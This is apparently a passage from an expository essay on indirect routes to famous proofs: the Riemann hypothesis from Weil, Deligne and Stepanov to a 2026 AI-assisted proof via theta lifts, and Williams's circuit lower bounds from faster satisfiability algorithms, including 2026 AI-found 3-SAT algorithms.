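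Someone who looked at the structure of the problem could have done better. By the end of 1986 the transfer theorem was complete, there was strong evidence that the intermediate statement was true, and the Langlands–Tunnell theorem offered a starting point at the prime 3, although Wiles needed months to notice it. But mathematicians had no general way to get from a Galois representation to a modular form. Wiles's criterion of 1991 did the most to change this, but it became public only with his lectures in June 1993, so until then nobody relying on published work could have seen how close the proof was.

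## The Riemann hypothesis, from function fields to the 2026 proof

The transfer theorem for Fermat's Last Theorem was complete eight years before the proof. The Riemann hypothesis was much less closely connected to its best-developed analogue, the version for curves over finite fields. Mathematicians have known how to prove that version since the 1940s, but it does not imply the original. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the original with the company's model Claude. They based their plan on one of the proofs for curves and took most of their tools from the theory of automorphic forms.

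### The hypothesis and its counterpart

The Riemann zeta function is defined for complex numbers s with real part greater than 1 by

$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n\ge 1}\frac{1}{n^s}=\prod_{p\text{ prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}.$$

The sum and the product agree because every whole number factors into primes in exactly one way. The function extends to all complex numbers except s = 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and its other zeros all have real parts between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that these other zeros all lie on the vertical line with real part 1/2.

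The zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The sum of Λ(n) over all n up to x is close to x, and a zero with real part β contributes an error of size about x^β. The hypothesis is therefore equivalent to the claim that the total error never grows much faster than √x.

For the counterpart, replace whole numbers with polynomials in one variable whose coefficients lie in a finite field with q elements. These polynomials also factor uniquely, with irreducible polynomials in the role of primes, and qⁿ serves as the size of a polynomial of degree n. There are qⁿ polynomials of degree n with leading coefficient 1, so their zeta function is

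$$\sum_{n\ge0} q^n\cdot q^{-ns}=\frac{1}{1-q^{1-s}},$$

which has no zeros at all. The "primes" are accordingly very regular. Over the field with two elements there are 99 irreducible polynomials of degree 10, and the analogue of the prime number theorem predicts 2¹⁰/10 = 102.4.

The problem becomes hard when we pass from polynomials to functions on a curve, much as Kummer passed from whole numbers to larger number systems. Take a smooth curve over the field with q elements, including its points at infinity, and let Nₘ be the number of its points with coordinates in the field with qᵐ elements. Then

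$$N_m=q^m+1-\sum_{i=1}^{2g}\alpha_i^m,$$

where g is the genus of the curve and the αᵢ are complex numbers that do not depend on m. The curve's zeta function is zero exactly where qˢ equals one of the αᵢ. Since the absolute value of qˢ is q raised to the real part of s, all zeros have real part 1/2 exactly when every αᵢ has absolute value √q. The Riemann hypothesis for a curve is thus a statement about counting points. For elliptic curves there are only two numbers αᵢ, and *the riemann hypothesis part 3* (2019), a blog post on this history, calls the resulting √q bound a "baby version" of the hypothesis. It is also the reason why the discrepancies in the Sato–Tate conjecture lie between −2√ℓ and 2√ℓ.

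### Weil's proof for curves

André Weil announced a proof for all curves in 1940, from a French military prison where he was held for failing to report for duty. He had only an outline, and had to rebuild the foundations of algebraic geometry before publishing a complete proof in 1948. In a letter from prison to his sister Simone, he compared number theory, curves over finite fields, and Riemann surfaces (curves over the complex numbers) to three partly legible texts on one Rosetta Stone. He hoped to translate what he could read in one into the others.

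His proof for curves shows how such a translation can work. Wang's *Statements of the Weil conjectures, proof for curves* gives a modern form based on the Hodge index theorem, which geometers first found for complex surfaces. The pairs of points on a curve C form a surface, C × C. The *Frobenius map* raises every coordinate of a point to the power q, and it fixes exactly the points whose coordinates lie in the field with q elements. So N₁ is the number of points where the diagonal Δ, the curve of pairs (P, P) on this surface, meets the graph Γ of the Frobenius map, which is also a curve on the surface.

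For a curve X on the surface, let h(X) and v(X) be the numbers of times that X meets a horizontal and a vertical copy of C. Define

$$\langle X,Y\rangle=h(X)v(Y)+v(X)h(Y)-X\cdot Y,$$

where X · Y counts intersections. The Hodge index theorem implies that ⟨X, X⟩ is never negative. This remains true for combinations of curves, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applies. A short calculation gives ⟨Δ, Δ⟩ = 2g, ⟨Γ, Γ⟩ = 2gq and ⟨Δ, Γ⟩ = q + 1 − N₁, and hence

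$$|q+1-N_1|\le 2g\sqrt q.$$

Since the same bound holds over all the larger fields, every αᵢ has absolute value at most √q. A symmetry pairs each αᵢ with q/αᵢ, which must also have absolute value at most √q, so the absolute value of αᵢ is exactly √q.

The proof depends on a certain quantity never being negative. To adapt the proof to the original hypothesis, mathematicians would need an analogue of C × C for the whole numbers, and many have looked for one.

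### Grothendieck's theory and Deligne's proof

In 1949 Weil conjectured that similar results hold for systems of polynomial equations in any number of variables, whose solutions form *varieties* of any dimension. These Weil conjectures set off one of the largest theory-building efforts in modern mathematics. In topology, *cohomology* attaches a series of vector spaces to a shape, and the Lefschetz formula counts the fixed points of a map by looking at how the map acts on them. Points over a finite field are fixed points of the Frobenius map. If varieties over finite fields had a suitable cohomology, with spaces H⁰ to H²ⁿ for a variety of dimension n, the number of points would be

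$$N_m=\sum_{i=0}^{2n}(-1)^i\,\mathrm{tr}\left(F^m\mid H^i\right),$$

where F is the action of the Frobenius map and tr is the trace of a matrix.

Alexander Grothendieck and Michael Artin developed such a theory, étale cohomology, in the early 1960s. It soon explained why the zeta function of a variety is a ratio of two polynomials, which Bernard Dwork had already proved by another method in 1960, and it gave the symmetry that Weil had predicted. The analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, that the eigenvalues of F on Hⁱ have absolute value q^{i/2}, remained unproved.

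Grothendieck planned to prove the last of Weil's conjectures by extending Weil's positivity argument to higher dimensions. He needed a supply of suitable subvarieties and a generalization of the Hodge index theorem, and he formulated both as the *standard conjectures*. These imply the last of Weil's conjectures, so he had a transfer theorem, but nobody could prove the standard conjectures, which were the intermediate statement.

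Pierre Deligne published a proof in 1974 that did not need it. He kept étale cohomology and replaced positivity with an idea that Robert Rankin had used in 1939 to bound the coefficients of modular forms. Zhou (2025) outlines the final stage of the proof in *Deligne's proof in Weil I (Completing the proof)*. Deligne cut the variety into slices, one for each point of a line, to argue by induction on the dimension. Part of the cohomology of the slices forms a family of vector spaces over the line. He needed to show that the Frobenius eigenvalues α on these spaces have the expected size, say q^{w/2}.

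He looked at the 2k-th tensor power of the spaces, whose eigenvalues include α²ᵏ. Because the power is even, the factors of the corresponding zeta function have no negative coefficients, so no single factor can have a pole closer to zero than their product does. Deligne could locate the poles of the product, because he knew how the spaces twist as one moves around the line. This gave

$$|\alpha|^{2k}\le q^{kw+1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad |\alpha|\le q^{w/2+1/(2k)}.$$

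Since k can be as large as we like, the extra term disappears. Nicholas Katz later found that the same trick gives a new proof for curves. Shi (2025) presents this proof in *Katz's proof of the Riemann hypothesis for curves*.

Grothendieck's route therefore worked, but only partly as planned. Deligne needed its general theory but not the standard conjectures, which were meant to complete it. An observer in 1970 who saw the partial results and the transfer theorem would probably have concluded that mathematicians should work on those conjectures.

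### Stepanov's elementary argument

In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved the Riemann hypothesis for a large class of curves over finite fields, using little more than the properties of polynomials. Enrico Bombieri extended the proof to all curves using the Riemann–Roch theorem, which STAGE's *The Bombieri-Stepanov approach to the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields* (2020) identifies as the one substantial tool from geometry. By the time of a talk by Lichtman (2020), mathematicians had reduced the whole proof to five pages.

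The equation y² = f(x) modulo an odd prime p, where f has odd degree d and no repeated roots, has two solutions for each x at which f(x) is a nonzero square. These x are exactly those for which u(x) = 1, where u = f^{(p−1)/2}. We want to show that the number N of such x is close to p/2.

A nonzero polynomial of degree D that vanishes to order M at each of N points satisfies MN ≤ D. Stepanov's idea was to construct a polynomial that vanishes to high order at all the points in question but whose degree is only slightly larger than Mp/2. He looked for one of the form

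$$H(x)=f(x)^M\sum_{j=0}^{J-1}\bigl(r_j(x)+s_j(x)\,u(x)\bigr)x^{jp},$$

where the rⱼ and sⱼ have degree less than (p − d)/2 and coefficients still to be chosen. For H to vanish to order M at a point, H and its first M − 1 derivatives must all be zero there.

Modulo p, the derivative of xᵖ is pxᵖ⁻¹ = 0, so the factors xʲᵖ behave like constants. The derivative of u is a constant times u·f′/f, so H keeps its form under differentiation. At the points we are counting, u(x) = 1 and xᵖ = x, so the k-th derivative there equals a power of f times a polynomial of degree less than (p − d)/2 + J + k(d − 1). Stepanov required every coefficient of these polynomials to be zero, which gives about Mp/2 linear equations, *however many points there are*. H has about Jp unknown coefficients, so once J is slightly larger than M/2, there are more unknowns than equations and a nonzero solution exists. Because d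 is odd, the terms in the sum all have different degrees, so they cannot cancel and H is not zero.

The degree of H is at most about (M/2 + c)p, where c depends only on d. Dividing by M gives

$$N\le \frac p2+\frac{cp}{M}.$$

With M = 1 this gives no useful bound, but the error shrinks as M, the order of vanishing, grows. M can reach about √p before the terms neglected here become too large. The error is then about c√p, the size that the Riemann hypothesis for curves allows. The same argument for nonsquares gives a matching lower bound, and a modified derivative extends the method to larger finite fields.

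This argument depends on multiplicity, meaning a high order of vanishing, which we detect by differentiating. The obstacle to using the argument for the original hypothesis is that there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

### February to October 2026

At least one deliberate indirect route was under way at the start of 2026. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey from February, describes what it calls a potential strategy, built on trace formulas and a quadratic form introduced by Weil. A calculation that uses only the primes below 13 reproduces the first 50 zeros of the zeta function, with errors from about 10⁻³ down to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. The survey also proves that the approximate zeros lie exactly on the critical line. To complete the proof, someone would have to show that these approximate zeros converge to the true zeros as more primes are included.

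The year's first major advance used Weil's quadratic form differently. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude first tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. In a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half, and Sumner's messages during that time were mostly encouragement.

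Claude combined recent extensions of Hugh Montgomery's 1973 methods with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. In the quadratic form, zeros on the critical line contribute positive directions and zeros off it contribute negative ones. Claude bounded the number of directions using first and second moments, averages that mathematicians can compute from the primes. As a simple example of such a bound, a symmetric matrix with trace t > 0 whose square has trace t₂ has at least t²/t₂ positive eigenvalues.

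Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a full proof. A bound on the share of zeros on the critical line also cannot prove the hypothesis by itself, because even a share of 100% in the limit would allow infinitely many exceptions.

On October 6 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, the weaker statement that no zero has a real part above some fixed constant less than 1. Earlier theorems had excluded zeros only from a region that keeps narrowing higher up the plane. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł said that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Alexander Dunn described the proof as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

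Some of those ideas came from Dunn and Radziwiłł. Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* notes that they had developed the tools for a different problem, about a bias in certain sums over cubes. Dunn had not expected them to be used this way, and on October 23 he thought it was too early to say whether the method would help with the full hypothesis. By then, Dean Cureton and Jesse Thorner's *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (2026) had extended a related result to the zeta functions of all number fields, using proofs that an AI system generated and checked. The hardest part was formalizing an existing theory of metaplectic forms, which are related to automorphic forms but defined on covering groups.

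### A chain in place of multiplicity

Alpöge had helped check the August result. He later recalled recognizing one of OpenAI's arguments as Stepanov's without the multiplicity. His timeline of the work with Claude begins on October 6, the day of OpenAI's release, with a determinant modelled on Stepanov's polynomial. The approach still lacked a substitute for multiplicity.

They found it in *theta lifts*. A theta function is a sum such as Σq^{n²}, which encodes how often a quadratic form takes each value. Some theta functions depend on two groups of matrices, and integrating an automorphic form on the first group against such a function produces an automorphic form on the second, called its theta lift. Repeating this gives a chain of lifts. Alpöge and Claude first obtained a multiplicity of 2, then saw that more lifts gave a higher multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested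 a chain of about √X lifts, each imitating one unit of multiplicity, much as Stepanov's best choice of M had been about √p.

On November 20 Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. It is 17,374,215 lines long, in 175,187 files, and came with only a four-page note (Fukui, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, 2026). The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, variants of the zeta function that multiply the nth term of its series by a periodic factor. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Lean's standard library, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

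Readable versions followed quickly. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page working guide that reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses without proving them. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines. By the end of the month, Liu's *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had turned Sernau's arrangement into a written proof of nearly 700 pages that relies on published theorems rather than the Lean code.

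Liu starts from a weighted sum over primes minus its expected value:

$$R(x)=\sum_{\substack{n\le x\\ n\equiv 1\,(q_0)}}\Lambda(n)\bigl(1-\chi_d(n)\bigr)\left(\frac1n-\frac1x\right)-\frac{\log x}{\varphi(q_0)}-c.$$

For the zeta function, q₀ is 18,480. The number d is an auxiliary prime, and χ_d(n) is 1 if n is a nonzero square modulo d, −1 if n is not a square modulo d, and 0 if d divides n. The function φ(q₀) counts the remainders modulo q₀ that share no prime factor with q₀, and c is a constant. The Riemann hypothesis follows if, for every δ > 0 and all large x, R(x) is at most a constant times x^{−1/2+δ}.

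This transfer theorem needs only an upper bound on R(x). Suppose some zero ρ had a real part greater than β, where β > 1/2. Liu chooses d so that the functions twisted by χ_d have no nearby zeros that could cancel the effect of ρ. The upper bound makes h(x) = x^{β−1} − R(x) nonnegative for all large x. By a theorem of Edmund Landau, the integral of h(x)x^{−s} then converges as s moves to the left, at least until s reaches a singularity on the real axis. There is no such singularity to the right of β, so the integral converges wherever s has a real part greater than β. But ρ would create a singularity in that region, so no such zero can exist. The symmetry of the zeta function then excludes zeros to the left of the critical line as well.

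The bound on R(x) comes from estimating one determinant in two ways. Liu takes a space of automorphic forms on a unitary group, a group of complex matrices that preserve a kind of length, and sends it through a chain of m theta lifts. The length m is the smallest power of 2 that is at least √x. After suitable scaling, the images are divisible by many primes p, to powers that grow in proportion to m. Dividing out these powers makes the images smaller, which gives an upper bound on the determinant that measures their volume. But the images still have an integral structure, and a nonzero whole number cannot be smaller than 1 in absolute value. A more elaborate version of this fact gives the lower bound. In simplified form, with D for the dimension of the space, G for the determinant and 𝓡 for a rescaled version of R(x) with small corrections, the two estimates are

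$$A-E_1\le \frac{\log G}{D}\le A-m\mathcal R+E_2.$$

The main term A is the same on both sides and cancels, leaving m𝓡 ≤ E₁ + E₂. After Liu undoes the scaling, the error terms are smaller than any fixed positive power of x, so dividing by m ≥ √x gives the required bound. In Stepanov's argument, dividing by M reduced the error in the same way.

### What the proof takes from automorphic forms and Galois representations

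The proof of the upper bound relies mainly on theta lifts. Liu uses the Siegel–Weil formula, which evaluates averages of theta functions, and "seesaw" identities, which relate lifts between different pairs of groups. Liu also uses estimates for orbital integrals, another standard tool, to show that the forms this method can control fill almost the whole space.

To prove the lower bound, Liu compares the determinant with versions twisted by auxiliary characters, and must choose each character so that the comparison does not introduce too many factors of a given prime. This choice relies on Galois representations attached to the automorphic forms, and on bounds for the Selmer groups of those representations. Wiles also had to bound Selmer groups in his proof. Liu's proof uses the Langlands correspondence to go from automorphic forms to Galois representations. Liu's outline does not use theorems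 like Wiles's, which go in the other direction.

The proof also uses Grothendieck's general theory, since the standard construction of such Galois representations relies on étale cohomology. The route from that theory to the original hypothesis has little to do with the standard conjectures.

*The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, November 29, 2026) extends the same determinant method to larger number systems. The extension also required an averaged form of Pierre Colmez's conjecture for the main term, recent theorems on the Brumer–Stark conjecture to bound the Selmer groups, and an improved quasi-Riemann hypothesis by Cureton and Thorner. The October work therefore helped generalize the result within weeks. For the Riemann hypothesis itself, Liu uses a classical theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions where Axiom Math uses the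 newer quasi-Riemann result.

### Forecasts and a map of the proof

*An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, recounts two forecasts made that year by Terence Tao, one of the most prominent living mathematicians. In March, Tao expected a proof to require either a new kind of mathematics or a link between fields that nobody had linked before. On a podcast in October, five weeks before the proof appeared, he said that AI still could not make headway on the Riemann hypothesis and predicted that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

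The October forecast was badly wrong about timing. The March forecast has held up better, at least in its second half. Liu's proof needs no new theory, but using a chain of theta lifts in place of multiplicity seems to be a new connection. Tao's error resembles Ribet's 1995 error about Serre's conjecture, since in both cases the main ingredients were already in the literature.

The number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Zador tried to measure this breadth by comparing the proof with four others in Lean. One was OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, found with AI, and the other three were found by humans, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. With Claude's help, he sorted the steps of each proof into 35 fields of mathematics, which he had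 defined by clustering about 30,000 highly cited papers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis covered the most fields (12) and had the largest share of links between steps in different fields (29%).

Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the whole analysis is automatic. It assigns steps to fields from the names of files and results, more roughly for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes than for the rest. Five proofs are also too few to separate the effect of AI from that of the problem. A Lean project's count can also rise with the amount of background it must build for itself, because a proof that uses mathematics the standard library covers well needs fewer files of its own. For judging indirect routes, the map's main weakness is that it treats all links between fields alike, so a link that specialists have used since the 1970s counts as much as one that nobody had made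 before October 2026.

### An indirect route or a recombination?

The finished proof has the structure of an indirect route, with a transfer theorem that derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on R(x) and an intermediate statement about determinants of automorphic forms. Alpöge and Claude found the intermediate statement and its proof in the same few weeks, so it had no history as a conjecture. In the case of Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, mathematicians had believed in modularity for decades before Wiles proved it.

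The main tools, theta lifts, Galois representations and Selmer groups, also grew out of other questions, and Liu could assemble the proof from published theorems. The plan came from Stepanov's argument, which was linked to the target only by analogy. The 2026 proof is therefore better described as a "recombination", although the theories it combined had taken many people decades to build. Some of those theories, étale cohomology above all, began as deliberate indirect routes to other targets.

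An outside observer would have had trouble predicting the proof. Stepanov's argument and its obstacle had both been public for 57 years. The two public advances of 2026 made real partial progress on the hypothesis, but the first used a method with a built-in limit, and experts could not yet tell how far the second would go. The most informative sign was the multiplicity of 2, which showed that lifts could replace derivatives at all. As with Wiles's criterion of 1991, only the people working on the proof knew about it.

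## Circuit lower bounds from faster algorithms

Outsiders could follow one indirect route in complexity theory from the start, unlike the work on the Riemann hypothesis. In May 2010 Ryan Williams, then a postdoc at IBM, published a transfer theorem that nobody had yet used. By November he had used it to prove a result that researchers had been unable to prove for about twenty years.

Complexity theorists study how much computation a problem needs. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most about a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a formula with n true-or-false variables true. Checking one choice is easy, but there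 are 2ⁿ of them. Every problem in NP translates into SAT, so a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would prove that P = NP. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, but as of early December 2026 nobody had proved it.

One way to attack the question is through Boolean circuits, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a separate circuit for each input length. Any program that runs in time T can be converted into circuits with O(T log T) gates, where O(…) hides a constant factor. A *lower bound* is a proof that a task needs at least a given amount of computation. As *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) points out, P ≠ NP would follow from a proof that some NP problem needs circuits whose size grows faster than every polynomial. A counting argument shows that almost all functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates, because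 there are too few small circuits to compute them all. Theorists had proved very little about specific functions. At the start of November 2026, the best lower bound for any function in P was about 3.5n gates, according to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026).

### Three barriers

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered machines with an oracle, which answers any instance of one fixed problem in a single step. They constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. A proof *relativizes* if it stays valid whenever all the machines in it get the same oracle. No such proof can settle P versus NP, because its conclusion would have to hold for both oracles. Diagonalization simulates all fast programs to construct a problem on which each of them fails at least once. It proves the *hierarchy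 theorems*, which state that machines can solve more problems with more time or memory, but it relativizes, so it cannot settle P versus NP on its own.

The second barrier concerns proofs that use the internal structure of circuits. In the 1980s theorists proved strong lower bounds for restricted circuits, usually by finding a property that no function with small circuits has. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called such a proof *natural* if a good share of all functions have the property and a program can test for it in time polynomial in 2ⁿ, the length of the function's table of values. That test would also distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones, which have small circuits but are designed to look random. If secure pseudorandom functions exist, as cryptographers assume, no natural proof can show that a problem lacks polynomial-size circuits. *The Switching Lemma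 shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) establishes a barrier of this kind without that assumption and identifies a proof of a known bound on shallow circuits for parity as natural.

By then theorists also had proofs that do not relativize. They replaced Boolean formulas with polynomials that take the same values at 0 and 1 but are also defined at other numbers. This technique led to the theorem IP = PSPACE, which equates the problems that a randomized verifier can check by questioning an all-powerful prover with those that a computer can solve in polynomial memory. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) cites it as a proof that does not relativize. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the idea of an oracle to cover this technique by letting some of the machines also query a polynomial version of the oracle. The proof of IP = PSPACE still works with these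 extended oracles, but P equals NP with some of them and not with others. A proof that still works with all of them is said to *algebrize*, and no such proof can settle P versus NP.

### The transfer theorem

In *Improving Exhaustive Search Implies Superpolynomial Lower Bounds*, Williams (2010) found a way to combine diagonalization with the internal structure of circuits. If an algorithm can decide whether a polynomial-size circuit with n inputs ever outputs "true", and beats 2ⁿ steps by more than any polynomial factor, then some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which checking a solution may take exponential time. Similarly, for many restricted classes of circuits, a slightly better algorithm for the class yields a lower bound against it.

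Researchers had already noticed that satisfiability algorithms and lower bounds often go together, but *Satisfiability Algorithms for Restricted Circuit Classes* (2013) notes that those examples gave no method for turning one into the other. Oded Goldreich, commenting on Williams's papers, found the strategy appealing because designing an algorithm seems conceptually easier than proving that something does not exist.

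Williams applied it to ACC⁰, the class of circuits with polynomially many gates but only a constant number of layers. Each gate may have any number of inputs, and the circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates as well as gates that test whether the number of true inputs is divisible by a fixed number m. Razborov and Roman Smolensky proved exponential lower bounds for prime m in the 1980s, as Aaronson recalled in *State of circuit lower bounds now slightly less humiliating*. But for m = 6, nobody had been able to rule out even that such circuits solve every problem in NEXP.

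### Why NEXP is not contained in ACC⁰

Williams assumed that they do and derived a contradiction with the hierarchy theorem for nondeterministic machines, which can guess a solution and then check it. *How Ryan's Circuit Lower Bound Works* (2010), an outline by Richard Lipton and Ken Regan, credits this theorem to Joel Seiferas. The theorem implies that a nondeterministic machine can solve some problem L in time 2ⁿ but not in time 2ⁿ/n.

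For an input x of length n, the usual translation into SAT turns the question of whether x belongs to L into a formula with 2ⁿ clauses, up to a polynomial factor. Each clause contains three variables. Just writing out the formula would take too long, but it is so regular that a small circuit can compute the ith clause from the binary digits of i.

A satisfying assignment is about as long as the formula, but the assumption implies that one can be described more briefly. In 2002 Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Wigderson showed that if every problem in NEXP has polynomial-size circuits, then every satisfiable formula of this kind has a satisfying assignment that a small circuit D can describe. D takes the number of a variable and outputs its value. Under the assumption, ACC⁰ circuits can also compute anything that ordinary polynomial-size circuits can, so D can be an ACC⁰ circuit.

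The machine can therefore guess D instead of the whole assignment. To check the guess, it builds another circuit, E, which takes a number i and computes the ith clause. E then uses three copies of D to look up the values of the clause's three variables, and outputs "true" if they violate the clause. D describes a satisfying assignment exactly when E never outputs "true". E has only n + O(log n) inputs, one for each binary digit of i.

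Trying every input of E would take 2ⁿ steps times a polynomial, which contradicts nothing. But Williams had an algorithm that decides satisfiability for ACC⁰ circuits with n inputs in time

$$2^{\,n-n^{\delta}},$$

where δ > 0 depends on m and the number of layers. This saving outweighs the polynomial factor, so the machine solves L in fewer than 2ⁿ/n steps, which the hierarchy theorem forbids. Hence NEXP is not contained in ACC⁰.

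The algorithm applies only if E is also an ACC⁰ circuit, including the part that computes the clauses. Williams had the machine guess an ACC⁰ version of that part and verify it. *Local reductions* (2013) made this step unnecessary with a translation in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

The algorithm relies on older work on the structure of ACC⁰. Williams first removed n^δ of the inputs by taking one copy of the circuit for every way of setting them and joining the copies with an OR gate. In the early 1990s Andrew Yao, Richard Beigel and Jun Tarui had shown how to rewrite an ACC⁰ circuit as a polynomial followed by a lookup table. If δ is small enough, the polynomial for the enlarged circuit still has few terms compared with 2ⁿ. To evaluate it at all 2^{n−n^δ} inputs without spending much time on each, Williams split the variables into two halves and built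 two matrices. One lists the values of each term's first half, the other lists the values of its second half, and their product contains the polynomial's value at every input. A method Don Coppersmith found in 1982 multiplies long, thin matrices like these in barely more steps than the product has entries.

In his May abstract, Williams had already given outsiders a reason for optimism by pointing out that researchers had found comparable small improvements over exhaustive search for many other hard problems. The required saving in running time was tiny, the implication from faster algorithms to lower bounds was proved, and ACC⁰ had a known structure for an algorithm to exploit. The early result was also partial progress, though a long way from the target. In a remark that MIT News later quoted, Aaronson compared P ≠ NP to walking on the moon and Williams's theorem to "a model rocket that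 gets a couple hundred feet into the air".

### Later extensions

*A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011), Williams's guide to his proof, suggested looking for an easier problem outside ACC⁰, because problems in NEXP are extremely hard. It also noted that the transfer theorem doesn't need a full satisfiability algorithm, only one that can distinguish circuits that never output "true" from those that do so on half of their inputs.

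Other results covered stronger circuits. *New algorithms and lower bounds for circuits with linear threshold gates* (2014) added a bottom layer of gates that compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold. The original transfer theorem did not cover these circuits because nobody knew how to simplify stacked copies of them, so Williams instead used an algorithm that counts satisfying inputs. The results listed in *Lower Bounds Against Sparse Symmetric Functions of ACC Circuits* (2020) also include quadratic bounds for certain two-layer circuits, and bounds showing that circuits fail on many inputs rather than just one.

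In 2018 Cody Murray and Williams proved that ACC⁰ circuits cannot solve every problem in nondeterministic quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent k in nᵏ may grow like a power of log n. This class is only slightly larger than NP, and much closer to it than NEXP is. To get this result, they proved a version of the 2002 theorem about witnesses that works for shorter running times.

If ACC⁰ circuits could solve every problem in P, and polynomial-size circuits could solve every problem in NEXP, then ACC⁰ circuits could solve every problem in NEXP. They cannot, so at least one of the two assumptions must be false. *Algorithms versus Circuit Lower Bounds* (2013) listed disproving either assumption individually as an open problem.

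### Time and memory

Williams used a similar combination in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025). He proved that any computation that takes t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard model of a computer, needs only O(√(t log t)) memory if it can run for longer. The previous bound of t/log t had stood since 1975.

The new ingredient came from James Cook and Ian Mertz's algorithm for the *tree evaluation problem*, where each node of a tree computes a value from the values of its children. The obvious method stores a b-bit value for every level, so a tree of height h needs about hb bits. Cook and Mertz reduced this to roughly b + h log b bits by reusing memory that already holds other data and restoring that data afterwards.

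Williams split the t steps into t/b blocks of b steps each. During one block, the machine can touch only a small part of its tapes, so the result depends on the results of only a few earlier blocks. Unfolding these dependencies gives a tree of height t/b whose values have about b bits. Cook and Mertz's algorithm then uses memory of about

$$b+\frac{t}{b}\log t,$$

and choosing b = √(t log t) makes the two terms equal.

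Once again, a better algorithm and a hierarchy theorem together give a lower bound. Some problems solvable in linear memory must take more than n^{1.99} steps. Otherwise, Williams's simulation would solve every linear-memory problem in less than linear memory, which the space hierarchy theorem rules out. Separating P from PSPACE this way would require lowering the simulation's memory bound from roughly the square root of t to arbitrarily small powers of t.

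### The 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a 1999 conjecture about 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables per clause. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^{cn} steps for some constant c > 0. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16 with no human input. When the number of clauses is proportional to n, the new running time is

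$$2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

*Local reductions* showed in 2013 that solving 3-SAT in time cⁿ, for some c below about 1.10, would give a function with two output bits that needs at least 3n gates. The 2026 algorithms are far faster than that for large n, and they gave the first superlinear lower bound for E^NP, the class of problems solvable in time 2^{O(n)} with an oracle for NP.

*Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) works through this argument and extends it to circuits with more powerful gates. The hard problem is to output a given bit of the first satisfying assignment of a formula like the one in Williams's proof. If circuits with s gates could solve it, a nondeterministic machine could guess such a circuit and use it to build the checking circuit E. The machine would then turn E into a 3-SAT formula with a variable for every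 gate, so the test would take 2^{O(s/√log s)} steps. If s were less than a small constant times n√log n, the test would take fewer than 2^{n/2} steps, contradicting the hierarchy theorem. The hard problem therefore needs at least a small constant times n√log n gates at infinitely many input lengths.

The algorithms are useless in practice, but that does not matter here. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reduced one of the thresholds for Anthropic's algorithm from 2^33858 clauses to 2^420, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

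The lower bound is weak because it exceeds n by at most about the factor that the algorithm saves in the exponent. A faster 3-SAT algorithm would improve it, but perhaps not by much. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) argues for returning to a 1990 conjecture and proves it equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm running in time 2^{n^{1−ε}} for any constant ε > 0. If the conjecture is true, this form of the argument cannot use a deterministic 3-SAT algorithm to prove even a bound of n^{1.01}.

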